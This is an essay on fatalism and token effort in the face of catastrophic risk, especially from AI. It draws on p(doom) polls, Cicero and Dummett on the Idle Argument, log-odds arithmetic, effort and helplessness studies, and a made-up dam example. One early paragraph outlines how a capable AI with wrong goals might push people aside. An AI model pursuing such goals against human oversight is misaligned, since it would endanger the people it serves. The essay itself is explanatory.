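# Fatalism and token effort in the face of catastrophic risk

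## What fatalism and token effort mean in the face of catastrophe

Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. Any harm it does is greatest when it concerns a catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of an event that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Nuclear war is the familiar example, and a disaster caused by artificial intelligence is a newer one. A fatalist about such a threat has an obvious reason to stop working on it. A related problem, token effort, is harder to spot. Some people stay busy with the threat for years, doing things that have no real prospect of reducing it.

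A 2023 comment in an online discussion of AI risk sharply describes both fatalism and token effort in a few sentences. Replying to an essay on how to keep calm while expecting the worst, the commenter thought that fear of doom wears people down until they give up without trying. Some quit openly, while others believe they are trying to prevent the disaster but have already given up. They are anxious, don't know what else to do, and don't expect their work to succeed, so they make a show of trying and leave undone the things that might have had a real chance.

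The commenter argued from a team video game they had played since about 2008. A match sometimes looks lost, and 99 times out of 100 it is, but in the remaining case the other side gets careless and the losing team wins, provided nobody has conceded. This is thin evidence about human extinction. A player with fifteen years of matches behind them knows roughly how often comebacks happen and can start again after a defeat, whereas nobody knows how often humanity would recover from a position that looked lost, and extinction allows no second try. The comment also claims that fear makes people quit, that it produces sham work which the people doing it mistake for the real thing, and that all this lowers everyone's chances. These are separate claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

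### One person, three responses

In an invented case, Nadia lives in a valley town below an old dam. A friend who inspects dams tells her that the wall is cracking and that he thinks it has a one in three chance of collapsing next spring. She believes him.

Suppose she goes to two town meetings where nobody listens, and stays home after that, though she still thinks the dam may fail. This is **withdrawal**, which means stopping work on a threat one still believes in.

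Suppose instead that she spends her evenings sharing articles about dam failures and signs a petition to an agency that has no authority over this dam. She could check the agency's authority in ten minutes but doesn't, and she sleeps better for having done these things. This is **token effort**, which is activity that relieves worry or looks like work on the threat, chosen without regard to whether it could succeed.

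Or she asks who can order the reservoir lowered. A council of seven decides, so she needs four votes. She brings her friend's measurements, loses five to two, and learns that the real objection was the cost of replacing the irrigation water. A month later she comes back with a price for that water. This is a **serious attempt**, meaning action that a person chooses, checks and changes according to whether it makes the catastrophe less likely.

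Serious effort differs from token effort in how a person chooses what to do. Expecting to fail doesn't make an effort token, though the 2023 comment treats that expectation as part of the problem. Nadia may privately give her council campaign one chance in twenty and still be making a serious attempt. Sharing her articles would be token effort even if she did it cheerfully, sure that they would save the town. An observer often can't tell which kind of effort she is making, since the same letter to the same official could be either. A fair test is to ask what she would do if she learned that the letter had no effect. If she would write another one just like it, the letter was probably token effort.

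Fatalism is a belief and withdrawal is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. Nadia might think that someone else could save the dam but that she couldn't. People who work on AI risk tell a similar second-hand story about a colleague. After years in the field, he had come to see the danger as larger and his own influence as smaller, and the second change mattered more to him. He left ordinary work to play video games, though he still takes on a short project when one looks especially useful. He has mostly withdrawn, but he isn't a fatalist, because a fatalist would have no grounds for thinking any project useful.

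### Why some people expect disaster from AI

In rough outline, the argument begins with companies trying to build AI systems that outdo people at nearly everything. Engineers train these systems on data instead of writing out their goals, so they cannot simply look up what a system is aiming at. A very capable system could pursue almost any goal, good or bad, which researchers call the orthogonality thesis. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. A sufficiently capable system with somewhat wrong goals would therefore have a reason to push people aside, and people would be in a poor position to stop it. The task of getting a system's goals right is called the alignment problem.

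There are objections at every step. One is that today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may be better able to understand what people value than earlier kinds of AI would have been.

The half-joking term **p(doom)** refers to a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. These estimates vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, in which 89 people answered the same questions before and after the talk. The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range in about an hour. For comparison, the paper cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a nearly identical question. Their median was 5 percent, but a minority with very high estimates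 pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent.

The Harvard figures don't measure public opinion or a trend since 2023, because the respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker, Soares, wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, runs a research institute devoted to the danger, and then co-wrote the survey. The changes in the listeners' estimates are more informative than the estimates themselves. Among listeners who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60 percent raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though ten people is too few to conclude much from. Still, if one talk can shift a newcomer's p(doom) by 12 points, the number is too unstable to base a life plan on.

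The wording of the question is worth a second look too. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The friend's one in three for Nadia's dam is an estimate of the same type: it holds if the reservoir stays full. An estimate like that carries no information about whether lowering the water would help, so a high one does not make anybody a fatalist. The Harvard audience didn't answer like fatalists either. After the talk 96 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 85 percent agreed strongly. (Agreeing with a sentence on a phone costs nothing, of course. It shows that they thought action worthwhile, and leaves open whether any of them took some.)

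### From the threat to the odds

PauseAI, a group that lobbies and protests for a pause in AI development, has its own account of why so few people act. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* sorts the obstacles by whether they make the subject hard to bring up, believe, understand or act on. Some have nothing to do with despair, such as the fear of ridicule. The AI researcher Jeff Clune recalls that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Other people follow friends and colleagues who are busy with something else, and carry on as if they had learned nothing.

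PauseAI points out that people have an inborn fear of heights and of large animals with sharp teeth, but not of superintelligent software. Stress can motivate those who do become afraid, but it can also paralyse them. One PauseAI writer reports feeling stressed and anxious while typing the organisation's page on the subject. PauseAI compares taking in the full weight of the problem to receiving a cancer diagnosis. People feel that they will die sooner than they wanted, and that the problem is too big and they are too small.

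Put this beside the 2023 comment and a common sequence appears:

1. **Perceived threat.** Someone comes to believe that the catastrophe is likely enough to worry about. Often the cause is a fear appeal, a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat.
2. **Judgement of efficacy.** They ask whether anything can be done. *Response efficacy* is the belief that an action would work, *self-efficacy* the belief that one can do it oneself, and *collective efficacy* the belief that a group can. Nadia may be sure that lowering the reservoir would save the town and equally sure that she could never persuade a council.
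3. **Emotion.** Fear, hope, anger or despair follows, depending on the answer.
4. **Choice of effort.** They withdraw, settle into token effort, or make a serious attempt.
5. **Effect on the odds.** The catastrophe becomes less likely, or it doesn't.

Each link is a claim that somebody could check, and none is obviously true. The order may be wrong. A person who already feels hopeless will probably judge every plan unworkable, in which case the emotion drives the judgement of efficacy. People most often take the last link for granted, but if Nadia's articles were never going to reach a councillor, the town is no worse off when she gives up on them.

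Two terms help with that last link. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and **log odds** are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each added bit doubles the odds. Moving from a 1 percent chance to just under 2 percent adds one bit (from 1:99 to 2:99), and so does moving from 50 percent to about 67 percent. A **threshold** is the number of contributors, or the total contribution, below which a joint effort achieves nothing. Nadia's threshold is four votes, so having only three councillors on her side would change nothing about the water.

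After listing reasons for feeling powerless, PauseAI tries to convince readers that they can make a difference by writing a letter, going to a protest, giving money or joining. It says that such actions "have a real impact" but offers no evidence alongside the claim. A short list of easy actions may be exactly right for somebody frozen by fear, but it would also suit somebody looking for token effort. Whether the letter is a serious attempt depends on who receives it, what it asks for, and whether the writer would notice if it failed.

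### What fatalism is not

Fatalism is most often confused with a high but honest estimate of the risk. A fatalist lets such an estimate settle what to do, where to direct attention and what to feel. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* treats each of these as a separate question from what to believe, even though its outlook is about as bleak as possible. In the essay, a parent quotes a letter that his or her wife wrote to their infant daughter. The letter warns that the world may not be around for much longer, but it hopes she will have a good childhood and offers her at least a house full of love. As for what to do, the essay advises continuing to get as much value as possible.

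Talk of acceptance is harder to classify. Rushkoff (2026), in *Embracing Apocalypse*, suggests that accepting collapse "may not be failure at all", and wonders whether surrender is the "last best hope for rising to this occasion". Since nobody can rise to an occasion on which nothing they do matters, Rushkoff seems to mean that people should accept the facts, which is compatible with fighting the danger. But a reader could easily take this as fatalism.

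Disbelief leads to the same inaction as fatalism. PauseAI repeats a claim that survivors of the attacks of 11 September 2001 waited six minutes on average before they began to leave the towers, and that about a thousand people first shut down their computers and finished other office tasks. On PauseAI's reading, they had not yet accepted that anything was badly wrong. A more vivid account of the danger might get a disbeliever to act, but it would presumably not help a fatalist, who already believes in the danger.

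PauseAI takes this too far, though, by explaining a good deal of scepticism about AI risk as a way of coping with fear. That is sometimes true. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who now warns about its dangers, says he hadn't wanted to think about them too much before. But people also doubt the risk because they have looked at the arguments and found them weak, and we can't tell which reason someone has from a low estimate alone.

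Dropping a bad project for a better one can also be mistaken for fatalism. When Nadia abandons the petition and turns to the council, the petition's organisers see one more person who lost heart. In a field where many projects fail, plenty of sensible people will look like quitters to their former colleagues. Where they put their effort next shows whether they gave up.

### Why climate change and nuclear war come into it

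Kestin and Soares note that comparatively little research has looked at how audiences assess the risk from AI and change their minds about it, while older threats have had decades of surveys and experiments on fear and effort. There is a case for treating AI and the older threats together in any case. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that superintelligence and climate change are instances of one recurring problem, which is that deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. For a single worried person the two are even more alike, because the threat is enormous, the decisions belong mostly to governments and large companies, and one's own contribution is tiny.

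Climate change and nuclear war are imperfect comparisons for AI risk, for different reasons. With climate change, half a degree less warming is better than half a degree more, so partial success counts and it is rarely literally too late. Nuclear war is closer to what people fear from AI, because it could be sudden and very few people control the weapons. But the world has had nuclear weapons since 1945 without a nuclear war between great powers. Someone who feels calm about them can point to that record, while no such record exists for machines more capable than people.

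## Whether bad odds are a reason to stop trying

Whatever threat a person has in mind, there is a very old argument that nothing they do about it can matter. Greek philosophers called it the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero gives it in *De Fato* (On Fate), a work of 44 BC that the Logic Museum website carries in Latin and English. A sick person is wondering whether to send for a doctor:

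1. If your fate is to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If your fate is not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call one.
3. Your fate is one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero points out that people who don't believe in fate still face the argument, because it works just as well if it starts from "it has always been true that you will recover". According to *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995), the argument was never as popular with critics as a rival that Richard Taylor published in 1962, but it has lasted far longer.

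### The step that fails

Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument that calling a doctor is pointless because fate has already settled whether you recover. He said that some facts are simple, so if Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. Other events are fated together with the things they depend on. It makes no sense to say that Laius will father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, or that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. The Logic Museum translation uses the word "condestinate" for such events. Recovery and the doctor's visit may be linked in this way, in which case both are fated.

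The same reply applies to anyone who thinks economics has already settled how AI will turn out. Even if they are right, it may have settled the outcome through what people do. But Chrysippus also allows that some outcomes, like the day of Socrates' death, are fixed whatever anyone does. We can't determine by logic alone whether an AI catastrophe is one of those, because that depends on facts about companies, governments and machines.

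Michael Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964) gives a modern version of the fatalist argument, which he recalls was popular in London during the bombing. As you set off for the shelter after the siren sounds, the fatalist argues that either a bomb will kill you tonight or none will. If one will, your precautions won't work, and if none will, you don't need them. People applied this even to single bombs, saying that each one either had your number on it or didn't.

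Some philosophers attack the first line by denying that statements about the future are true or false yet. Dummett thinks this doesn't help much, because the fatalist can start again from "either it will become true that a bomb kills you, or it will become false". He finds the mistake in the half about survival. Suppose you will in fact survive the night. Then "if you stay in bed, you will survive" is true in a loose sense of "if", simply because you will survive. "If you stay in bed, a bomb will kill you" can also be true in that sense. Both sentences are true as long as you go to the shelter, because you would have to stay in bed for either to be false. So the first sentence is no evidence that the shelter is useless, and the argument doesn't rule out that you will survive only because you go there.

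The fatalist assumes an outcome and then asks what a precaution could add, but the precaution may be what causes that outcome. If Nadia's town is still there next summer, it may be because the council lowered the water.

Dummett concedes that if you can predict from causal laws that an event won't happen, you can't consistently believe that you could bring it about. Someone who was certain, on such grounds, that humanity will not survive AI would have to conclude that they can't help. That conclusion doesn't follow if they only put the probability at 99.9 percent, or if their estimate assumes that nobody intervenes.

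### When effort changes the odds too little

Most people who give up on AI risk accept that effort can make a difference but think the difference is too small to bother with. Yudkowsky described this feeling in an April 2022 essay that proposed "death with dignity" as a goal for people who expected to lose. He wrote that when the chance of survival is low enough, doubling it only takes it "from 0% to 0%".

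The usual way to judge such a case is to compare the expected benefit with the cost. An effort is worth making when

Δp × V > C

Here Δp is how much the effort raises the probability of avoiding the catastrophe, V is the value of avoiding it, and C is the cost of the effort in the same units as V, including what the time and money could otherwise have done.

Suppose a collapse has a one in three chance of happening and would kill 600 people in Nadia's town, and lowering the water would remove the danger. If she has a one in twenty chance of persuading the council, her campaign cuts the probability of disaster by 1/20 × 1/3, or one in sixty. That saves ten lives on average, which is easily enough to justify a few months of evening work, even though she will probably lose.

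This rule does not include the starting chance of success. Bad odds count against an effort only if they make Δp small, and whether they do depends on how effort changes the probability of success.

### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky's picture of this is a **logistic success curve**. If b is the log odds of success in bits, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 2^−b)

On a graph this makes a stretched S. It is almost flat on the left, where success is very unlikely, steep in the middle, and almost flat again near certainty. One bit, a doubling of the odds, adds very different amounts of probability at different points on the curve:

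| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after one bit | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1:999 | 2:999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1:99 | 2:99 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 2:1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 95% | 19:1 | 38:1 | 97.4% | 2.4 |

A simple model gives one reason to expect effort to add bits at a steady rate. Suppose that alignment research succeeds if its quality exceeds an unknown bar T, and that its quality is the researchers' average, m, plus or minus some luck that follows a logistic distribution with spread s. Then the natural log odds of success are (m − T)/s, so each unit of quality adds the same amount wherever the bar is. If luck followed a normal distribution instead, a unit of quality would add about twice as many bits when the chance of success is 0.1 percent as when it is 50 percent. Nobody has measured the distribution for AI, and it could have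 some other shape.

An advantage of bits is that people who disagree about the odds can still agree about progress. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of picking a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 is worth about 3.3 bits whether the lock has three dials or ten. The chance of opening it with one guess goes from one in a thousand to one in a hundred if it has three dials, and from one in ten billion to one in a billion if it has ten. An optimist and a pessimist would agree on how much they had learned and disagree only about whether to expect the lock to open.

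Few people will ever supply a whole bit alone. But if the chance of survival is 0.1 percent, someone who adds a thousandth of a bit raises it by about 1 in 1.4 million. With eight billion people alive, that saves roughly 5,500 lives on average, more than most people could hope to save in a career. The person's own chance of survival rises by the same tiny amount, and hardly anyone would give up a career they liked for that. Effort can therefore change the odds too little to matter to people who care only about themselves, but enough to matter to people who care about everyone.

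### If the gloomy model is wrong

The table takes the starting chance as known, and for AI nobody knows it. Take someone who is 90 percent sure that humanity's chance is 0.1 percent, and 10 percent sure that it is 50 percent. One bit now gains them

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 16.67 ≈ 1.76 percentage points

This is more than seventeen times what the bit would gain if they were certain of the gloomy figure. About 95 percent of the gain comes from the possibility that their gloomy model is wrong. Even if that possibility had a probability of 0.6 percent instead of 10 percent, it would still supply half of the total gain.

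Yudkowsky would warn against counting on pleasant surprises. He says that when people are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, their rocket usually blows up sooner than expected rather than going just where they wanted on half the fuel. He is probably right that more errors turn out badly than well, but a good one can change the value of trying far more. At a 0.1 percent chance of success, one bit, or a doubling of the odds, adds about 0.1 percentage points. If the position is actually hopeless, only that small gain is lost, but if the odds are actually even, one bit adds 16.7 points. Suppose there is still a 10 percent chance that the estimate is wrong, and that nine in ten such errors mean the position is hopeless. That leaves a 1 percent chance that the odds are even. One bit then adds 0.26 points on average, and almost two thirds of that comes from the 1 percent.

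But this calculation rests on a weak assumption, that the same work is worth one bit whichever model is right. If AI turns out to be easier to control than the pessimist thought, a project aimed at the hardest version of the problem might add almost nothing, because simpler methods would have worked without it. Pessimists who take the arithmetic seriously would spend some time on work that helps if they are mistaken.

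The 10 percent figure also needs evidence. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post in a series about standards of argument, objects to people who assign a "nontrivial" probability to an implausible claim without new evidence and then rely on enormous stakes to justify acting on it. With stakes that high, even 1 percent is enough, and anyone can keep naming more high-stakes claims of the same kind. The classic case is Pascal's Wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the best bet. Critics replied that there might equally be a god who rewards unbelievers. The post is about claims of enormous stakes, but its objection applies to an invented 10 percent chance of averting a catastrophe as much as to an invented 10 percent chance of the catastrophe itself.

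In this case the pessimist has a reason for hope that they didn't invent. The median respondent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the chance of disaster at 5 percent, which leaves a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. Those researchers may well be wrong, but if they are right, one bit of improvement, which doubles the odds of avoiding disaster, raises that chance by 2.4 percentage points. Someone who was 90 percent sure of the gloomy figure and gave the researchers' estimate the remaining 10 percent would still get almost three quarters of their expected gain from the possibility that the researchers are right.

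### Whether to count bits or percentage points

Yudkowsky proposed log odds of survival as the unit for measuring how much a project helps. One objection is that people who chose between causes by counting bits would often choose badly, because a bit gained at even odds raises the probability of survival about 167 times as much as a bit gained at 0.1 percent. If the stakes are equal, a tenth of a bit on a problem with even odds adds 1.7 percentage points, whereas a full bit on the 0.1 percent problem adds 0.1.

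A critic of the essay found that maximising expected log odds can be a bad policy for someone who wants humanity to survive. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed 0.5 percent chance of survival and a coin toss that gives either a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance. The toss is better, because it gives a 0.55 percent chance overall. But averaging the log odds of its two results gives the equivalent of only 0.32 percent, so someone following the policy would turn it down. They could also have a reason not to find out how the coin had landed, because the toss would look worse to them on average once they knew.

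Yudkowsky replied that people should play for absolute probability in the long run, and care about log odds in the short term, while the visible progress is still tiny. Starting from 0.1 percent, ten bits bring the chance to about 51 percent. The first bit adds a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds almost 17, but the tenth adds that much only because the other nine came first. Log odds are appealing as a short-term guide because people who felt rewarded only by percentage points would have stopped long before the tenth bit.

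He compared this to a gambler who stakes only part of his money on each bet. A 51 percent chance of doubling everything against a 49 percent chance of bankruptcy looks good on the last bet of the night, but bad if many more bets are to come. The comparison works only if there will be further chances to gain bits and no single move could win a large amount of probability. The critic's other doubt was that a person who truly expects to gain more bits ought to raise their estimate of survival now, and would then no longer be so near the bottom of the curve.

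The dispute matters less in practice than it seems. Bits and percentage points always give the same ranking of two certain improvements to the same problem from the same starting point. The rankings can differ for gambles and for choices between different problems. In those cases, the decision should be based on percentage points, though it is still reasonable to feel pleased about gaining bits.

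### Assuming that the plan will work

If most of the value of effort comes from the unlikely case where things are better than they look, someone might decide to assume that case. Yudkowsky imagines a person with a clever scheme for saving the world who ignores strong arguments that it can't work, because if those arguments are right, "we're all dead anyways".

He objects that people rarely stop at one such assumption. They meet another unwelcome fact, set it aside for the same reason, and are soon planning for a world that almost certainly isn't theirs. Three independent assumptions that each have a one in ten chance of being true have only a one in a thousand chance of all being true. He also thinks that desperate schemes usually do damage, partly because the people who invent them have got used to dismissing counterarguments, and partly because the schemes use up money and talent. He expects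 any good luck to help people who have kept facing the facts and are in a position to use it, and thinks it is much less likely to be the particular miracle that somebody's plan required.

He bases these claims on experience and gives no data for them. His rule of thumb is that a plan in a field like this one that seems 40 percent likely to work has no real chance, which is surely too strong to apply everywhere. The logical part of the warning holds up better, as another calculation shows. The same person as before puts 90 percent on the gloomy figure and 10 percent on even odds. They consider a scheme that depends on an assumption with a 1 percent chance of being true. If the assumption holds, the scheme adds 40 percentage points to humanity's chance. If it doesn't, the scheme wastes people and goodwill, and halves the odds of success.

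The schemer counts only the first possibility, where a 1 percent chance of gaining 40 points is worth 0.4 points on average, and ignores the other 99 percent on the grounds that everyone dies in it. But the person gave even odds a 10 percent chance, and halving even odds lowers the chance of survival from 50 percent to 33 percent. Allowing for the chance that the assumption fails, that loss and the tiny one in the gloomy case average about 1.7 points. Subtracting the 0.4-point gain leaves a net loss of about 1.3 points.

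The schemer and the person who allows for model error both care about unlikely good outcomes. But the person who allows for error weighs every possibility by its probability, including any harm the plan would do, while the schemer treats one possibility as certain and ignores the others. The schemer also chooses that possibility because the plan works only if it is true, whereas the 10 percent for model error should come from evidence, such as disagreement among informed people or the pessimist's own record of mistakes.

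Some assumptions of this kind are fine. Nadia plans her campaign as if the dam will last until the council's next meeting, since the campaign would be useless if the dam fell sooner. This is sound because the dam will probably last that long, and she loses little by planning this way if it doesn't. But the same assumption would be a poor reason to leave her children's beds on the ground floor tonight, because moving them matters most if the dam falls early. She can move the beds and still prepare for the meeting.

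### When stopping is right

A low chance of success is never enough by itself to justify stopping, but the rule gives two good reasons to stop. The first is that the effort has a better use. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a man who decides early in life to build a time machine because one would be immensely valuable. The evidence against it grows, but he can't bring himself to quit because the stakes are too high, even though he could have been inventing flying cars. The stakes are high, but they multiply a Δp that has shrunk almost to nothing, and the result has to be weighed against everything else he might have built.

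Effort may be better saved for the same work at another time, or the time better spent resting. Yudkowsky says that he worked hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50 percent. After he came to expect failure, he took some time off and tried a little less hard. This fits slightly awkwardly with his advice to count bits, because a bit counts the same whatever the current odds. It fits well with the expected-value rule, which implies that a tired person should save the most exhausting effort for when it would most raise the probability of survival. The value of one person's effort can also depend on how much others do, particularly where a project needs many people before it achieves anything.

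The second good reason to stop is that the effort does harm, so that Δp is negative. Larger stakes then make the case against acting stronger. After losing the vote, Nadia could break into the control house at night and open the sluices herself. She isn't an engineer, and draining a reservoir too quickly can make a weak dam collapse, so she should stop if she has no better plan.

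## When fear leads to effort and when it leads to giving up

Nadia could calculate that her council campaign is worth a few months of evenings and still never start it. Psychologists have studied when people try harder and when they give up, mostly with memory tests, hand grips and health warnings. None of these is much like facing the end of the world, so applying the results to AI risk takes some guesswork. But the studies do test an assumption in the 2023 comment, that people who expect to lose stop trying.

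### How effort changes with difficulty

Jack Brehm and Elizabeth Self set out **motivational intensity theory** in 1989. It starts from the idea that people avoid wasting energy. They should therefore put in only as much effort as a task needs, and only if success is possible and worth that much effort. In symbols,

effort = D, if success is possible and D ≤ M

effort ≈ 0, otherwise

where D is the effort the task needs and M is the most that the person would put in for the sake of succeeding. Effort rises with difficulty until the task becomes impossible or stops being worth it, and then it collapses.

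A bigger prize increases effort only when the smaller one was not enough to justify the task. *Advancing Issues in Motivation Intensity Research* (Gendolla, Wright and Richter, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of offering someone $10, $20 or $30 to lift a weight they would lift for $10. They would strain equally hard for each offer, because the weight is the same. If they wouldn't lift it even for $30, or knew it was too heavy for them, they would make equally little effort for all three offers.

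A fatalist stopped because success looked impossible, so on this theory a description of how terrible extinction would be raises M and changes nothing.

People often don't know how hard a task is, and the theory predicts that they will then try about as hard as success is worth to them. Nobody knows how hard it is to make very capable AI safe, so the theory implies that a worried person who admits this will work roughly as hard as they care. It predicts that effort will collapse only in people who are confident that the task is impossible. The theory makes a similar prediction for tasks where each bit of extra effort earns a bit more, as when someone is paid a dollar for each lift. Climate change is roughly this kind of problem.

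To test these ideas, most studies have measured effort by its effect on the heart, because self-reports and performance are unreliable. People like to look hard-working and may not know how hard they tried, and a skilled person can do well without trying. When the nervous system readies the body for action, the heart contracts more forcefully. This shortens the *pre-ejection period*, the time between the electrical start of a heartbeat and the opening of the aortic valve, which is about a tenth of a second at rest.

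In *Task difficulty effects on cardiac activity*, Richter, Friedrich and Gendolla (2008) gave 64 people a memory task at four levels of difficulty, the last impossible. Over the first three levels, the heart's response grew with difficulty, measured by both pre-ejection period and systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a blood pressure reading). At the impossible level, both responses were low, as Brehm and Self would have predicted.

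Mood also affects effort. In experiments that Gendolla and colleagues review, researchers used music, videos or personal memories to make people cheerful or gloomy before a mental task. The gloomy ones judged the task to be more demanding, and their blood pressure rose more while they did it. The effect vanished when the researchers gave people reason to doubt that they could judge the task by their mood. If gloom makes every task look harder, it should lead people to put more effort into easy tasks and quit difficult ones sooner.

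### Whether people really stop

A person whose heart responds weakly may still be making an effort. In *Evidence Against the Primacy of Energy Conservation*, Stanek and Richter (2016) measured effort more directly, as the force with which people squeezed a handle. In two of their experiments, psychology students imagined that the handle was a clogged ketchup bottle and earned five Swiss centimes if they squeezed hard enough to free the ketchup. The required force was 50, 100, 150 or 500 newtons. None of the students could manage 500 newtons, which is about the weight of a 51-kilogram person. The researchers told them that some targets might be beyond them and that they were free not to squeeze.

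Eighty students each faced a single target, and another 20 faced all four in random order. The average peak force, in newtons, was as follows:

| Force required | Students who faced all four targets | Students who faced one target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 138.4 | 120.3 |
| 100 | 156.6 | 152.8 |
| 150 | 177.5 | 176.5 |
| 500 (impossible) | 68.5 | 145.5 |

The force students used rose with difficulty and fell at the impossible target, as the theory broadly predicts. But they squeezed harder than they needed to at every target they could reach, and most kept squeezing at the one they couldn't. Only four of the 20 students who faced all four targets practically stopped at the impossible one, and none of those who faced only the impossible target did, although each had already failed 40 times before the measurements began.

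In the last row, force was about 60 percent lower than for the hardest achievable target among students who faced all four targets, but less than 20 percent lower among those who faced only one. A likely reason is that students with winnable trials still to come were saving their strength for them. Stanek and Richter didn't test this, and the comparison is between separate experiments. If this explanation is right, laboratory studies that give participants nothing else to do will understate how readily people give up on AI risk, because someone who thinks the problem is hopeless can spend their time on something else.

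Stanek and Richter then reviewed the older studies. They found 55 that included a condition in which the researchers had expected people to stop trying, and 40 of these reported enough about blood pressure to analyse. The combined blood pressure data were more than 10^56 times as likely if people had kept up some effort as if they had stopped altogether. For the pre-ejection period, with 11 usable studies, the ratio was about 58. Earlier researchers had apparently seen the drop in effort they expected and not checked whether it fell to zero.

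Those ratios are less dramatic than they look, because they are evidence against effort of exactly zero and don't measure how much effort remained. Some participants may not have realised that the task was too hard for them. Students in a laboratory may also squeeze a handle to please the experimenter, or because it is little trouble. Still, believing that success is impossible seems to reduce effort much more reliably than it ends it. Someone who applies 70 newtons to a bottle that needs 500 is more like the people in the 2023 comment who go through the motions than the ones who quit.

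### Learned helplessness

The students given the impossible target were right that they couldn't reach it. In the first experiments on **learned helplessness**, by contrast, the animals could have succeeded but didn't try.

In the 1960s, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania accidentally found that dogs which had received a series of electric shocks later failed to escape from shocks in a different box, where they only had to jump a low hurdle. Other dogs learned to jump very easily. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, students in the same laboratory, suspected that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe how they tested this with three groups:

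1. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel.
2. Each dog in the second group had a partner in the first. Its shocks started and stopped with its partner's, so it received exactly the same shocks but could do nothing about them.
3. The third group received no shocks.

All the dogs then went into the box with the hurdle. The first and third groups learned to escape, but the second group failed. Since the first two groups had received identical shocks, the difference had to come from whether the dogs could stop them. In a further experiment, dogs that first had shocks they could stop were protected against the effect of later shocks they couldn't stop. Seligman and Maier called this "immunization".

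The theory of learned helplessness explains why animals given shocks they can't control later fail to escape shocks they could. According to the theory, an animal compares the probability that the shock will end if it acts with the probability that it will end if it doesn't. If these are equal for every possible action, the animal has no control. Once it has learned this, it expects the same in future and has less reason to try. Fatalism is the belief that the two probabilities are equal for everything one could do. Later experiments used loud noise or unsolvable anagrams to test whether a lack of control also led to later failure in people.

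Maier and Seligman reversed part of this explanation in 2016. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity, not something the animals had to learn. An animal can learn that it has control, and this switches the passivity off.

The evidence comes mainly from rats, some of which could stop shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. Shocks that a rat couldn't stop strongly activated a group of brainstem cells that release serotonin. Activating these cells with a drug, without any shocks, produced the same helplessness, and blocking them prevented it. The brainstem is poorly placed to detect whether turning a wheel stopped a shock. On the newer account, part of the prefrontal cortex detects control and quietens the brainstem cells, and after one experience of control it responds differently to later shocks. This account helps explain why helplessness wore off in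 two or three days, which would be odd if the rats had learned a lesson about how the world works. The brainstem cells stay oversensitive for about as long.

On the original theory, people become passive by learning from failure that nothing works. If the revised theory applies to people who fear a catastrophe, months of frightening news could make them passive even if they had never tried anything, and the experience of having some effect might help them more than proof that action is useful. But nobody has shown that reading about AI acts on the brain like inescapable shocks, and most of the rats in this work were male. Stress hormones also rose just as much in rats that could stop the shocks as in rats that couldn't, so a person who feels dreadful is not necessarily helpless.

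Not everyone who gives up has learned helplessness. The dogs were wrong to give up in the second box, because jumping would have worked, but someone who leaves AI safety after ten years of failed projects may have judged those projects correctly.

### What a frightening message does

People usually learn about a catastrophic risk from a warning, which they then have to interpret. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the **extended parallel process model** in 1992 to explain why some warnings lead people to act and others lead them to avoid the subject. She built on earlier work by Howard Leventhal, who had distinguished between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it.

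Suppose Nadia puts a leaflet about the dam through a neighbour's door. According to the model, he goes through these steps:

1. **He appraises the threat.** He asks how bad a collapse would be and how likely it is to affect him. If his house is on a hill, he puts the leaflet in the bin and that is the end of it.
2. **He becomes afraid.** If the threat seems serious, fear gives him a reason to keep thinking about it.
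3. **He appraises efficacy.** He asks whether lowering the reservoir would work (response efficacy) and whether he could do what the leaflet asks of him (self-efficacy).
4. **He controls the danger or controls his fear.** If efficacy seems high enough for the size of the threat, he acts on the danger, perhaps by going to the council meeting. If it doesn't, he acts on the feeling instead. He might stop reading about the dam, decide that engineers always exaggerate, or get annoyed with Nadia for trying to scare him.

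In Witte's model, the level of threat determines how strongly a person reacts, and the level of efficacy determines whether he tries to reduce the danger or goes into denial. A more frightening leaflet should therefore help if he thinks he can do something, and drive him further into denial if he doesn't. In motivational intensity theory, by contrast, higher stakes make no difference to someone who thinks the task is impossible.

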